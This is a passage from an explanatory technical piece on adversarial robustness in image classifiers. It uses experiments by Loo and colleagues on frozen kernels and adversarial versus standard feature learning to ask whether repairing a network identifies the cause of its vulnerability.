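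The proof assumes that the student cannot represent one feature, and it allows training attacks only along the feature in each image, so it doesn't fully describe ordinary adversarial training. The same process might still explain a result from Loo and colleagues. The kernel they froze after 10 epochs of adversarial training supported higher robust accuracy than the one they froze after 100 (62.1 against 55.5 per cent). Longer training may have added memorised noise to features that were already robust.

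### Why a repair doesn't identify the cause

New features that make a network robust may have corrected a weakness that existed before any feature learning. In experiments by Loo and colleagues, for example, the classifier on the initial kernel had a robust accuracy of zero.

Loo and colleagues found that a classifier became harder to fool when it moved from initial to standard features. With standard retraining in both cases, robust accuracy rose from zero on the initial kernel to 41.4 per cent on the standard one. Clean accuracy rose too, but that can't explain the whole gain, because the attack fooled the first classifier on every image it had got right and the second on about half. To show that standard feature learning adds vulnerability, one would have to find that the same move makes a classifier easier to fool at similar clean accuracy.

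A successful repair shows that the task allows a more robust classifier at the given radius, so the data alone didn't make the vulnerability unavoidable. Freezing the features can show how much of the repair requires new ones. Compared with standard features and standard retraining, switching only to adversarial features raised robust accuracy by 14 points, while switching only to adversarial retraining raised it by 35. If the 76.2 per cent withstands stronger attacks, the main fault in the standard network was how it used its features, but if it doesn't, new features may account for most of the improvement.
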